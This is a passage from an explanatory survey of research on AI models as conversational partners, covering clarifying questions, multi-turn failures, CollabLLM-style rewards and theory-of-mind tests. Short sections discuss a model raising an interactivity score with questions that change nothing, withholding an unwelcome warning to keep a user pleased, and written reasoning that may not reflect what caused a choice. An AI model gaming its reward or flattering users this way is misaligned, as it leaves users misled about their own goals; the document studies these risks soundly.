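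The rules in RealCLI partly allow for this. If an instruction has several possible meanings, the agent can ask or state which one it is assuming. It should ask before doing something irreversible, but it loses points for producing a long plan for a trivial task. However, the scores don't account for the user's time. The simulated user answers every question and eventually provides all the information anyway, so an agent doesn't directly lose points for asking too many questions.

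There are reasons to involve someone other than to save time, though. In the maze, the person only wants to finish in as few turns as possible. But Ruth may want to choose the music herself because she enjoys it, even if her assistant would choose just as well. People may also need to stay involved to catch mistakes, and Li and colleagues warn against using their results to justify less human oversight where the consequences are serious.

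It is also much harder outside a maze to tell when the person has something to add. Ruth's assistant is probably being considerate if it chooses the napkins without asking her, but if it books the 14th without asking, it has missed the one question that mattered. Counting the assistant's questions would not distinguish between these two cases.

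## Conversation records, and training models to clarify and plan ahead

One way to find out when a question was needed is to take a real conversation between two people, cut it off just before one of them speaks, and see what a model writes instead.

In 2023, Shaikh and colleagues took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which people gave emotional support, taught English by chat, or tried to persuade someone to donate to charity. For each message by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the real conversation up to that point and had it write the next message. They left the model's earlier messages out of the conversation, so the model and the person always replied to the same words.

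Two of the researchers labelled a sample of messages by hand, and GPT-4 labelled the rest. GPT-4 often confused clarifications with follow-up questions until the researchers gave it examples. They mention that the two can be told apart by putting "OK" in front of the question. A follow-up still sounds fine ("OK, are you happy about the new job?"), but a clarification sounds odd ("OK, do you mean the small hall?").

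On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than the people's to contain a grounding act. These are the shares of messages that contained each act, with the person's first and GPT-3.5's second:

| Conversation | Follow-up question | Acknowledgement | Clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9%, 10.8% | 12.9%, 1.1% | 3.1%, 0% |
| English lessons | 12.0%, 11.6% | 16.6%, 5.7% | 3.8%, 0.6% |
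| Persuasion | 8.2%, 1.7% | 6.1%, 1.8% | 0.3%, 0% |

The average combines very different cases. In the English lessons, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions almost as often as the teachers did. Even people rarely asked for clarification, so a partner that seldom does may be doing fine, as long as it asks at the few moments that matter.

GPT-3.5 mostly missed those moments. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its timing matched the person's at about 0.11 for follow-up questions and almost 0 for clarifications. But people agreed with each other only at about 0.38 on the emotional support conversations, so there is often no single right moment to ask.

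Telling GPT-3.5 to ask questions when necessary made it ask too many. In emotional support conversations, the share of its messages with follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42%, about 1.5 times the rate for people. Shaikh and colleagues call the improvement in timing minimal. That seems a little harsh for follow-up questions, where agreement with people on when to ask more than doubled, from 0.12 to 0.26. The timing of clarifying questions became slightly worse than chance.

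GPT-4 did about as badly as GPT-3.5 in the same test, and both models are now outdated. The method would also be limited with any other model, because each turn starts again from the human conversation, so nobody has to deal with the consequences of what the model wrote.

### Who repairs a real conversation

Logs of real use do contain those consequences. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues studied two sets of logs in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025). One was WildChat, whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their conversations. The other came from Bing Chat, a commercial service that also ran on OpenAI's models. They compared both with MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person plays the assistant.

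Users corrected the chat models in 18% of their messages ("I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python") and reworded an earlier request in another 5%. Users with a human assistant made corrections in only 3%. Users also did most of the clarifying with the chat models, in 6% of their messages compared with 2% of the models'. The models instead gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their messages, compared with 5% for the human assistants. In WildChat, about one session in nine began with the user repairing or rewording a request from the previous half hour.

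Users also sent nearly sixteen times as many follow-ups as the models. Some imbalance is expected, because users are there to make requests, and a request such as "Can you make it longer?" counts as a follow-up. Even with human assistants, users sent 1.7 times as many. Comparing the two ratios is more informative than looking at the first alone, though the researchers point out that people brought different tasks to the three services, which makes direct comparisons difficult.

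Users were more likely to signal a misunderstanding if their previous message had also signalled one. In WildChat, the chance was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% after such a message. Early misunderstandings may cause later ones, but some requests are probably hard throughout, and researchers can't distinguish these explanations using the logs.

The models acknowledged too much in these logs, whereas GPT-3.5 had acknowledged too little in the earlier study, but this is mostly because the two studies defined acknowledgment differently. The 2023 study counted a message only if it did nothing but acknowledge, like a plain "I see". The 2025 study also counted repeating part of the request, as in "I can help you write a story", which chat models do constantly. The researchers think this repetition gives users a false sense that the model has understood. Clark treats repetition as strong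 evidence of understanding, but it is weak evidence from a system that repeats requests whether or not it then misreads them.

The same team then built a test, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. They trained a program to predict from the opening message alone whether the user would later have to correct something, clarify something or follow up. A model passes if it asks the right kind of question where the program predicts one of these, and answers directly where it doesn't. The models tested, from 2024 and early 2025, averaged 23%. They did almost perfectly on the messages that needed no question, but asked the right kind of question in only about 2% of the others.

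The four kinds of message are about equally common, so a model that never asked anything would score 25%. The 23% score, which the researchers describe as worse than random guessing, therefore means that these models almost never asked. It is less clear that they should have. One message that supposedly calls for clarification is "What causes tailbone pain?", but many people would rather have a list of causes first. The program that sorted the messages was also only modestly better than chance at predicting what users would do next. When the researchers used its predictions to tell a small model when to ask, the score rose to 54%, but much the same predictions had determined which answers counted as right.

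Vishwarupe and colleagues describe a similar imbalance in a 2026 benchmark by Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, where current systems gave overly long replies and left most of the work of reaching an understanding to the human. But the flagship models in the November 2026 teamwork benchmark usually kept asking questions when a teammate had the deciding fact. Newer models may have become much better at asking when a task clearly depends on it, without asking any more often in ordinary chat.

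### What a log leaves out

A log contains what people typed, so researchers have to guess what they intended. If Ruth's conversation about the invitation stops after the first draft, she may have been happy with it, or she may have given up and written the invitation herself. If she starts again ten minutes later with nearly the same request, she may be unhappy with the first draft or want a second one to choose from. Either way, the new request is labeled as a restart after a failure.

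The model's intentions are even harder to read. Shaikh and colleagues did not have the hidden instructions that Microsoft gave Bing Chat, so they couldn't tell which habits came from the model's training and which from those instructions. They also say that describing a model's grounding acts does not imply that the model understands anything. As with Ruth's transcript, a clarifying question doesn't show why the model asked it.

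Conversation logs are most useful for showing who does the work. In these logs, users did most of it, which Vishwarupe and colleagues call weak collaboration. This is evidence against the models meeting two of the five conditions, mutual support and common ground, regardless of whether the models had any intention to cooperate.

### Why a question scores badly

Training may explain much of this. When a rater compares single replies, a question is at a disadvantage regardless of how useful it is.

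Suppose Ruth asks for an invitation to Tom's party without saying whether it should be formal or jokey, and she is equally likely to want either. A rater gives a draft 8 out of 10 if the tone is right and 4 if it is wrong, so drafts average 6. A reply that only asks about the tone gets 3, because it contains no invitation. Training on these scores teaches the model to write a draft instead of asking.

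We can now score the whole conversation. The right invitation is worth 10 points to Ruth. We subtract 1 point for the effort of answering a question, and 2 for the effort of reading a wrong draft and explaining the problem. Asking first then scores 9. If the model can fully recover from a wrong draft, drafting first scores 10 half the time and 8 the other half, which also averages 9. But if the second draft keeps some of the stiff phrases from the first and is worth only 6, a wrong guess scores 4 in total, and drafting first averages 7.

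| First reply | Rater's score | Whole conversation, full recovery | Whole conversation, poor recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A draft | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| A question | 3 | 9 | 9 |

The rater prefers the draft in every case, because the consequences of a wrong guess come later and fall on someone else. As in an assistance game, asking isn't always better than drafting. The model should draft at once if it is more than about 83% sure of the tone when recovery from a wrong guess is poor, or only a little more than 50% sure when recovery is full.

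There is some direct evidence that preference training works this way. In 2023, Shaikh and colleagues trained a small open model and saved ten versions at each stage. Training on example replies did not consistently change its grounding. During preference training, however, the timing of its grounding acts matched people's less and less. In the preference data, 13.8% of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. Those preferences were synthetic, and some replies may have been rejected for other reasons. But models trained on feedback from real people also produced fewer grounding acts after preference training.

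The argument applies only to training that scores one reply at a time. It also implies that answering too early does less harm when models recover well from a wrong start.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took tasks with known answers and split each instruction into pieces called shards. One problem asks how long Jay needs to get to 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The user then reveals at most one more fact per turn: that the fight is with his sister, how many snowballs he makes an hour, how many he wants, and how fast they melt.

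A model that answers before it is told about the melting will give three hours. The right answer is five, because eight snowballs melt each hour, leaving Jay with a net gain of only twelve. By the last turn the model has every fact it needs, so the only question is whether it starts again from those facts or patches its earlier answer.

The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries, maths and summaries, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. On average, performance fell by 39% when the instruction arrived piece by piece. As a control, they gave the models all the pieces at once as a list. Performance stayed at 95% of the original, so the rewording didn't cause the drop.

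The models had become somewhat less able and much less consistent. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and compared the good runs with the bad ones. Performance in the good runs fell by only about 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. A model given the same facts might solve a problem in one run and fail completely in the next.

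They trace this to several behaviors. The models proposed full answers too early and filled in missing details with assumptions. They then relied on those answers when new facts arrived, which made later answers bloated, and they gave too little weight to the middle of the conversation. The problem appeared even in two-turn conversations, and reasoning models did no better, perhaps because their longer replies contained more assumptions.

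Most of the obvious remedies helped only a little. Warning the model that the instruction would come in pieces improved performance by about 1%. Repeating all the earlier facts at every turn raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59 to 65, still far below the 93 it got with the complete instruction. The researchers advise users to ask the model to collect all their requirements into one message, then use that message to start a new conversation. This is sensible advice, but it again leaves users to fix the problem themselves.

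They regard the study as a stress test and think real conversations probably go worse, because their simulated user always supplies every fact in the end and never gets frustrated. The scoring was also generous, since a model got credit for its best answer at any turn. But most real users would give Jay's five facts in fewer than five messages, which would help the model, so it isn't clear how large the drop would be with people.

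### Where newer models stand

Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming. Laban suspected that accuracy would drop more when users change their minds.

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, checked this in July. They distinguish three things a user can do during a conversation. Someone looking for a restaurant in New York may add that she is vegan, change New York to Brooklyn, or stop looking and ask for a table. In their test each change happens twice, either alone or together with the others, and the conversation always ends on a task with a known answer. These are the results for GPT 5.5, in percent:

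| What the user does | Maths | Database queries | Web research | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the whole task at once | 99 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Adds details | 96 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Changes details | 97 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Switches tasks | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

Changing a detail was fairly harmless. In maths and database queries, performance suffered mainly from switching tasks, which requires the model to keep some of what the user said and drop the rest. In web research, adding details late was much worse than changing them. Each test used between 50 and 200 tasks, so differences of a few points may be chance, but GPT 5.5 clearly does much better at maths than the older models did when information arrives gradually. The two studies split their tasks differently, so the improvement can't be measured exactly.

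GPT 5.1 scored zero at programming whenever the user switched tasks, because it kept using up the 100 tool calls it was allowed per turn, mostly on looking through files. It scored 50% when the user only added details and 62% when the user only changed them. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only two points at programming when the user added details, changed them and switched tasks.

Tack and colleagues also looked at whether models lose track of what the user wants, or know it but fail to act on it. When asked to state the user's current wish in maths conversations, GPT 5.1 was right 98% of the time after two added details but only 82% after two switches. When the correct wish was restated for GPT 5.5 at every turn, its score on database queries with switches rose from 65% to 75%, still short of 80%. So both problems occur. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark from the same month, Grok 4.5 showed the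 second problem. It remembered that a user had a cat and knew that lilies are poisonous to cats, but then recommended other flowers that are also poisonous to them. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the first problem when it reported an outdated price after several revisions, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were steadier.

This matters for mutual responsiveness, because a partner helping Ruth plan a party has to adjust when she drops the sit-down meal, keeps the budget and moves on to the music. By mid-2026 the best models could usually follow one such change but were still less reliable after several.

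### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

If scoring single replies causes part of the problem, developers could score what a reply leads to. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way in *CollabLLM*. They judged each reply as follows.

1. The model writes a possible reply to the conversation so far.
2. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, plays a user with a particular goal, such as a certain article or a working piece of code. The two continue the conversation for a few turns, and they do this several times, because it could go in different directions.
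3. A program scores each of the resulting conversations as a whole.
4. The average of these scores is the reward for the original reply.

Wu and colleagues call this average the multiturn-aware reward. If *h* is the conversation so far, *m* the reply, *f* a possible continuation and *g* the user's goal, it is

MR(*m* | *h*, *g*) = E[*R*(*h* + *m* + *f* | *g*)]

where E means the average over the continuations that might follow *m*. The score *R* of a whole conversation *t* has three parts:

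*R*(*t* | *g*) = success(*t*, *g*) − min(λ × tokens(*t*), 1) + interactivity(*t*)

The first part, success, measures how well the final result meets the goal, for example whether the code passes its tests. The second part is a penalty for text the user has to read and write. The constant λ (lambda) sets how steep the penalty is, and the penalty has a maximum of 1. For the third part, another language model rates how engaging and interactive the conversation was, from 0 to 1.

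In the example of Ruth's invitation, suppose two simulated conversations that follow the question about tone score 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.5 and 0.7 − 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.1. The question's reward is their average, 1.3. If the conversations that follow an immediate draft score 0.9 and 0.5, the draft's reward is 0.7. The question gets the higher reward even though it contains no invitation, because the reward includes the better invitation that comes later.

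One of the paper's examples works the same way. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. Without asking anything, the untrained model writes one that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words. The trained model first asks what the user needs. A reward for the helpfulness of that single reply favours the immediate code. A reward for task success alone gives both replies zero, because the code is wrong and the question contains no code. A reward based on looking two or three turns ahead strongly favours the question.

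Wu and colleagues used these rewards to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. In one version, they built example conversations from the highest-scoring replies and trained the model to imitate them. In another, they gave it pairs of replies and trained it to prefer the one with the higher reward. They then continued training with new replies that the model produced as it learned, so that the comparisons reflected its current behaviour.

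They tested the trained model on writing documents, programming and difficult maths problems, again with a simulated user. The middle column gives results for the original model when it was instructed to ask questions.

| Measure | Original model | Told to ask | Trained on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target article (out of 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that pass their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
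| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity in writing (out of 100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the best alternative, from a low starting point. In maths, a 32% improvement means four more problems solved in every hundred. Conversations also became shorter, and rewards based on later turns as well worked better than the same kind of scores applied only to the immediate reply.

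The trained model seems to have learned more than a fixed habit for each task. After training only on programming, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions in a reading test, compared with 16% for the original model. But it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%, so it had become better at recognizing when to ask but also asked too often. Its overall accuracy rose, though a user with clear requests might have preferred the original.

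### What people thought of it

The study also had 201 people, recruited online, each write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, without knowing which. Those with the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those with the original and took 10.4% less time. The model that had only been told to ask questions wasted people's time, and they took longest with it.

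Their comments are more informative than the averages. One person wrote that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", with no discussion. Someone who used the trained model liked its questions for "making you think of things you never thought of". This is useful evidence because simulated users can't really test that kind of help. But another person complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given it, which looks like grounding but shows that the common ground has been lost.

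The participants rated their own documents straight after writing them, and the study does not show whether anyone else liked them. The writing was also short and low-stakes. Still, real people saved time with a model trained with only simulated users, which is better evidence than a higher score from another language model.

### Learning to wait

*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) is a successor to CollabLLM, which Wu also led. It starts from the observation that a model solves a problem well when it gets all the facts at once and badly when it gets them one at a time. Since the model evidently has the ability to solve the problem, the paper uses it as its own teacher.

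They first trained small open models on conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for a missing fact and answers only when it has all the facts. This made the models wait too often. In the second stage, one copy of the model received all the facts in a single message, while another received them over several turns and wrote its own replies. They then trained the second copy, token by token, to give the final answer the first would give.

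Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on maths problems given in pieces rose from 44.7% to 71.7%, about the same as when it got all the facts at once. The first stage alone raised it to 55.6%. Across five models, the method raised performance to 92–100% of the single-message level. It also shortened most conversations, because the models stopped writing long answers based on invented numbers. With a little extra training, the improvement carried over to database queries and commands for other software.

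Chen and colleagues conclude that the problem is the models' behaviour, not a lack of ability. This fits the experiments in which models working together improved when someone told them to ask and check. But prompts alone did little here, and sometimes made things worse, so a habit can be hard to change even when a model has the ability.

The models that learned to wait were small, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained with a simulated user who always provided the missing facts and never changed the goal, so waiting was nearly always right. But Ruth might never mention the tone of the invitation because she has no opinion about it, and an assistant that kept waiting for one would frustrate her. In a small extra test, where the user gave a wrong number and corrected it later, one of the trained models did about as well as with a user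 who made no mistakes. The training did not include switching tasks, which gave GPT 5.5 the most trouble in maths.

Other projects in 2026 tried reinforcement learning on the same problem. One rewarded models both for correct answers and for holding back when they lacked information. Chen and colleagues argue that this approach is resource-intensive, because each step requires whole conversations, and that it is hard to tell from a single score at the end which turn went wrong.

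### The user's goal or the user's approval

A model trained like CollabLLM behaves more like a partner. This may be because it has acquired something like the user's goal, or because it has learned which moves lead to conversations that score well. Both would produce the same behaviour in most conversations.

The reward combines success on the task, which reflects the user's goal, with an interactivity rating, which reflects how the conversation comes across. A model could raise that rating by asking questions that sound thoughtful but change nothing. The results show a slight sign of this. One of the other trained versions matched the target articles best, at 38.5, but scored 78 for interactivity, while the version that scored 92 for interactivity matched them less well, at 36.8. The difference is small, and both versions did better than the original model on both measures. But the doubling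 of the interactivity score is the least impressive result, because that rating was used in training as well as in the test.

Unlike the reward in an assistance game, the measure of success here is a proxy for the user's own goal. It is how closely a document matches an existing article, or whether the answer to a known maths problem is correct. GPT-4o-mini simulates the user, so a model could learn to serve the simulated user very well and still misjudge a person like Ruth.

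The reward also covers only what happens before the simulated conversation ends. That is more than a single reply, but Ruth's goal is a good party weeks later. If the assistant helps her plan it for the 14th, when Tom is away, she may give the conversation full marks and discover the mistake when he doesn't turn up. Longer simulations would help only if they included the party.

None of this proves that the model has only learned to please. What a model learns can differ in either direction from what its reward measures. A waiter who starts out attentive for the tips may come to care whether people enjoy their dinner. On an account like Bratman's, a model that keeps working towards the user's aim and revises its plan when that aim changes has at least part of what a shared goal requires.

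*Found in Conversation* largely avoids the problem because its second stage doesn't rate the conversation. The model learns to answer as it would have if it had been given all the information at the start. This improves its use of common ground, but doesn't make it care any more than before about outcomes, such as how Ruth's party goes.

Researchers could learn more from cases where pleasing the user conflicts with serving her goal. Suppose Ruth loves the plan for the 14th, says thank you and is about to close the window. A model that is working towards the party should still mention Tom's holiday, but one that has learned only to make conversations go well has no reason to, since that would spoil a happy conversation. The CollabLLM study did not include a test like this, and a single warning wouldn't show that a model was serving the user's goal, because a developer can reward warnings too.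 It would be more convincing if the model gave such warnings in many unfamiliar situations, including ones where they annoyed the user.

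## What models represent about their partners

To warn Ruth that Tom will be away on the 14th, an assistant needs the two dates, but it also has to work out that she would want to know and that she hasn't noticed the clash, even though she mentioned the holiday herself. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend "theory of mind". Partners in Bratman's account need a good deal of it, because each has to know what the other intends.

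### False beliefs

In the best-known tests of theory of mind, the test-taker has to say what a mistaken person believes. For example, a woman finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that is full of popcorn, and she can't see inside. The test-taker knows about the popcorn, so to answer that she thinks it contains chocolate, they have to keep her belief separate from the facts.

Some early chat models seemed to pass. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a 2024 study by Michal Kosinski that used forty newly written tests, so that models could not have memorised the answers. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. But in 2023, Tomer Ullman found that small changes to such stories could make GPT-3.5 fail. In one, the bag is transparent, so the woman can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original test but did not recognise that this changed her belief.

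The two results are compatible because GPT-4 was the more capable model. But Ullman's result shows why passing is weak evidence. A model could learn from other stories about mislabelled containers that the answer is usually whatever the label says.

### What Mary knows and what she will do

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 1,147 two-sentence stories about everyday situations. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The models had to say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and whether paying would be reasonable.

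Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers have since added newer models, and these are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
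| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-5 almost always recognised that people like Mary didn't know the crucial fact, but in about a third of the stories it predicted that they would act as if they knew it. It did worse than guessing when judging whether they had acted reasonably, probably because it relied on the facts in the story rather than on what they knew.

The researchers then reminded some of the older models of their own answer to the first question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67% to 97% on what the person would do, and from 25% to 84% on whether it was reasonable. The model could evidently use the information but often didn't without a reminder, much like the agents that worked together better when told to ask and check. GPT-4o improved too, but reached only 42% on whether the person's action was reasonable.

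### Using beliefs in action

A model that predicts what Mary will do is still only answering a question. Researchers distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to report someone's beliefs when asked, from functional theory of mind, the ability to take those beliefs into account when acting. An assistant could correctly answer "Has Ruth noticed that Tom is away?" and still book the hall without telling her.

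*LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2025) separately tests three things a partner has to do. It asks three multiple-choice questions about each of 66 situations from four cooperative games: one about the surroundings, one about what the partner intends or needs, and one about the best next move for the team. In one situation, a cook is about to put the third and last onion into a soup, and the other cook has to decide what to do next.

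The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, answered over 80% of the questions about the surroundings correctly. It also did fairly well on the questions about its partner, but it got under 40% of the joint planning questions right, so knowing what a partner needs was not enough to choose a good move. Most models did worse on the questions about the partner than on those about the surroundings.

The models also played the games, including Hanabi, in which players can see each other's cards but not their own and have to give each other hints. GPT-4 Turbo scored about 13 out of 25 when playing with a copy of itself, while programs trained for the game scored about 24. When the researchers removed a step in which GPT-4 Turbo interpreted its partner's actions before choosing its own, its score fell to about 10. However, GPT-4 Turbo did no worse with an unfamiliar partner, whereas one trained program's score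 dropped by half. That program had learned by playing with copies of itself and may have come to depend on their habits.

These models are several generations old. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested a newer one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, along with 13 smaller or lighter models. Two copies of a model play, for example, a tailor and a surgeon. Both see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", and they win if they pick the same word without communicating. The best choice depends on what each knows:

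| What the players know | Best word | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's job | Stitches | It relates to both jobs |
| The tailor knows the surgeon's job, but not the reverse | Scalpel | The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring |
| Neither knows the other's job | Bicycle | It doesn't depend on either job |

Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the best word almost every time in the first two cases. In the second case, most other models did so in only 20–30% of games. They usually failed because the tailor chose "fabric" or "stitches", as if the surgeon knew who the tailor was. In the third case, even Gemini struggled unless it was prompted to think about what the other player knew.

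No people played the game, so it is unclear how many would choose "bicycle". But the mistakes in the second case are clearer, because the tailor's prompt specified that the surgeon didn't know the tailor's job.

### A house with locked-off rooms

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave teams of agents household tasks in a simulated home. Each agent could enter only some of the rooms, had private information and could send only a few messages. The researchers first checked that agents could complete each task when everyone had all the information. After each attempt, they asked the agents about one another's knowledge, such as what state a teammate thought the fridge was in.

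On the hard tasks, the seven models succeeded in about 5% of attempts on average but answered 45% of the questions about their teammates correctly. No model completed any of these tasks in all three attempts. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often report what their partners know but can't reliably use it.

This is probably too strong. The program that generated the tasks based them mostly on earlier ones that models had failed, especially for the hard set, so it selected for situations in which agents act badly. On the standard tasks, the seven models averaged about 19% on both measures, and the two Gemini models did better at completing tasks than at answering the questions. Completing a task also requires a whole team to take many correct steps, so a success rate of 5% isn't directly comparable with a score on single questions.

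The researchers examined 40 failures and found that 37 were due to how agents handled what they and their partners knew. In one case, an agent knew which cabinet its partners needed but told them only after they had put an object on the wrong one and used up their messages. In another, an agent kept asking its partner to do something in a room the partner couldn't enter. Ruth's assistant would make the first kind of mistake if it mentioned Tom's holiday only after paying for the hall.

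### Predicting an opponent

Models can also use theory of mind against an opponent. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play a version of rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned to three different depths. The deeper programs took more account of how the other player was likely to reason. GPT-5 scored higher than people at every depth, and its scores rose as the programs reasoned more deeply, while people's scores fell slightly.

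In another game, a worker chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer chooses whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did in the worker's role. Three older models improved when the researchers had them predict the employer's choice before making their own. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance, yet its earnings still rose by about 40%. It had previously shirked almost every time, so it may have gained mainly by becoming less predictable. A better result therefore doesn't always mean that a model understands the other player better.

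GPT-5's results are good evidence that it can adapt to another player's reasoning, but both games are competitive. Deceiving people requires theory of mind at least as much as cooperating with them does, so these results don't show whether GPT-5 would use this ability to cooperate.

### Looking for the user inside the model

Researchers can also study what a model has inferred about its user by examining its internal states. As the model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers. Researchers can train a simple program, called a probe, to predict something about the user from these numbers, such as their age group.

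*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) used this method on LLaMa2Chat, an early open chat model. If *x* is the model's internal state and *θ* the list of weights a probe has learned for "older adult", the probe calculates

σ(*x* · *θ*)

where σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The higher the number, the more strongly the state indicates that the user is an older adult.

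The researchers could also make the model treat the user as older by adding a multiple of a probe's weights to the state. This worked better with a second probe, trained for control, than with the one that read the state most accurately. They suggest that the reading probe's weights pushed the state outside the range the model normally produces.

In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), users introduced themselves to several models, with or without stating their demographic group. Probes reached 100% accuracy in identifying the group within the first half of the models' layers. When a user has stated their group, though, a probe may only be recovering what they wrote.

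Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe's score means little without two other numbers. The floor is how well a simple program can predict the same thing from obvious features of the input, and the ceiling is the best anyone could do with all the input. What matters is how much of the distance between them the probe covers:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose a probe scores 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.7. If the floor is 0, the probe has recovered 86% of what there was to find, but if the floor is 0.5, it has recovered only half. Garg used floors based on the text alone to re-examine four influential probing studies, one of which claimed that models represent their users' demographics. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text itself largely explained others. For example, if a user mentions her grandchildren, a reader can guess that she is older without looking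 inside the model. A probe's accuracy alone therefore can't establish that a model has built up a picture of its user, though the model may have done so.

The experiments that alter the model's state are less open to this objection. If changing the state changes how the model treats the user, the model must be using something in it. But an age group is only a small part of what a partner needs to know. Keeping track of Ruth's budget and what she wants for Tom is much more useful to her, and a guess based on her age could even get in the way.

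### Judging who did their share

Partners also have to judge one another's contributions. In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues compared the judgments of people and three older models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4, about an imaginary game show in which two contestants try to lift a box. Each contestant's force is their strength multiplied by their effort, and the pair succeeds if their combined force is at least the weight of the box.

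Suppose the box weighs 7. Ann has a strength of 10 and makes 30% effort, while Bob has a strength of 5 and makes 60% effort. Each exerts a force of 3, so together they fall 1 short. Ann could have made up the difference by raising her effort to 40%, but Bob would have had to raise his to 80%.

When two contestants exerted the same force, people blamed the stronger one more for not trying hard enough, while the models blamed both about equally. Across all the cases, the best explanation of people's judgments combined how hard the contestants tried with whether either could have changed the result by trying more or less. The models mostly judged by force alone.

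When the contestants succeeded, GPT-4's judgments still correlated with people's (r = 0.90), because someone who tries harder often exerts more force. So a model can agree with people most of the time while judging on a different basis. As a teammate, it might fail to notice that a capable colleague is making little effort, and blame one who is struggling. However, the models had to reply with only a number, and newer models that reason before answering may do better.

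### Signs of attention to a partner

In *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior*, Shaji, Hassan and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that agents keep their partners in mind. Two players in a simple video game have to change the colours of four boxes to match four others. Some colours require an axe and others a pickaxe, and each player has only one of these tools.

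Language models searched the game records for five behaviours: considering what the partner knows or can do, planning around the partner's actions, reflecting on one's own actions, attributing unspoken thoughts or feelings to the partner, and asking for clarification. Agents showed all five, both with copies of themselves and with the 27 human participants.

Shaji and colleagues call these behaviours emergent because nobody had explicitly trained the models to produce them. But the agents may simply have been following instructions, since each was told that it was a collaborator and that it should be perceptive of its partner's actions and try to help.

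The behaviours also predicted success poorly. Agents running on Qwen3-Coder asked for clarification and planned around their partners the most, but finished only half of their games, partly because they forgot which tools and actions they had. MiniMax-M2 took its partner into account much less and sometimes repeated work the partner had already done, yet it finished 96% of its games. GLM-4.6 was more balanced and finished 98%.

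A remark such as "You seem frustrated" could count as theory of mind even if the partner was not frustrated. To show that an agent understands its partner, researchers would also have to check whether its guesses are right and whether it acts on them.

### Why written reasoning is imperfect evidence

Reading what a model writes before it acts sometimes reveals a mistake, though it may not settle these questions. In one story that Gu and colleagues used, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the toolbox was dangerous, so the neighbour would keep away and alert animal control. This reasoning left out the fact that the neighbour didn't know the snake was there.

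But a model generates its written reasoning like any other text, not as a direct record of the calculations that produce its actions. The reasoning may leave out something that influenced the model's choice or give a reason that didn't. In the company game, o3's note about a "bargaining chip" fits its refusal to share information but doesn't prove that the thought caused the refusal.

Correct reasoning about what a partner knows may also not improve coordination. Rocca and colleagues found many games in which both players correctly described what each of them knew and still failed to choose the same word.

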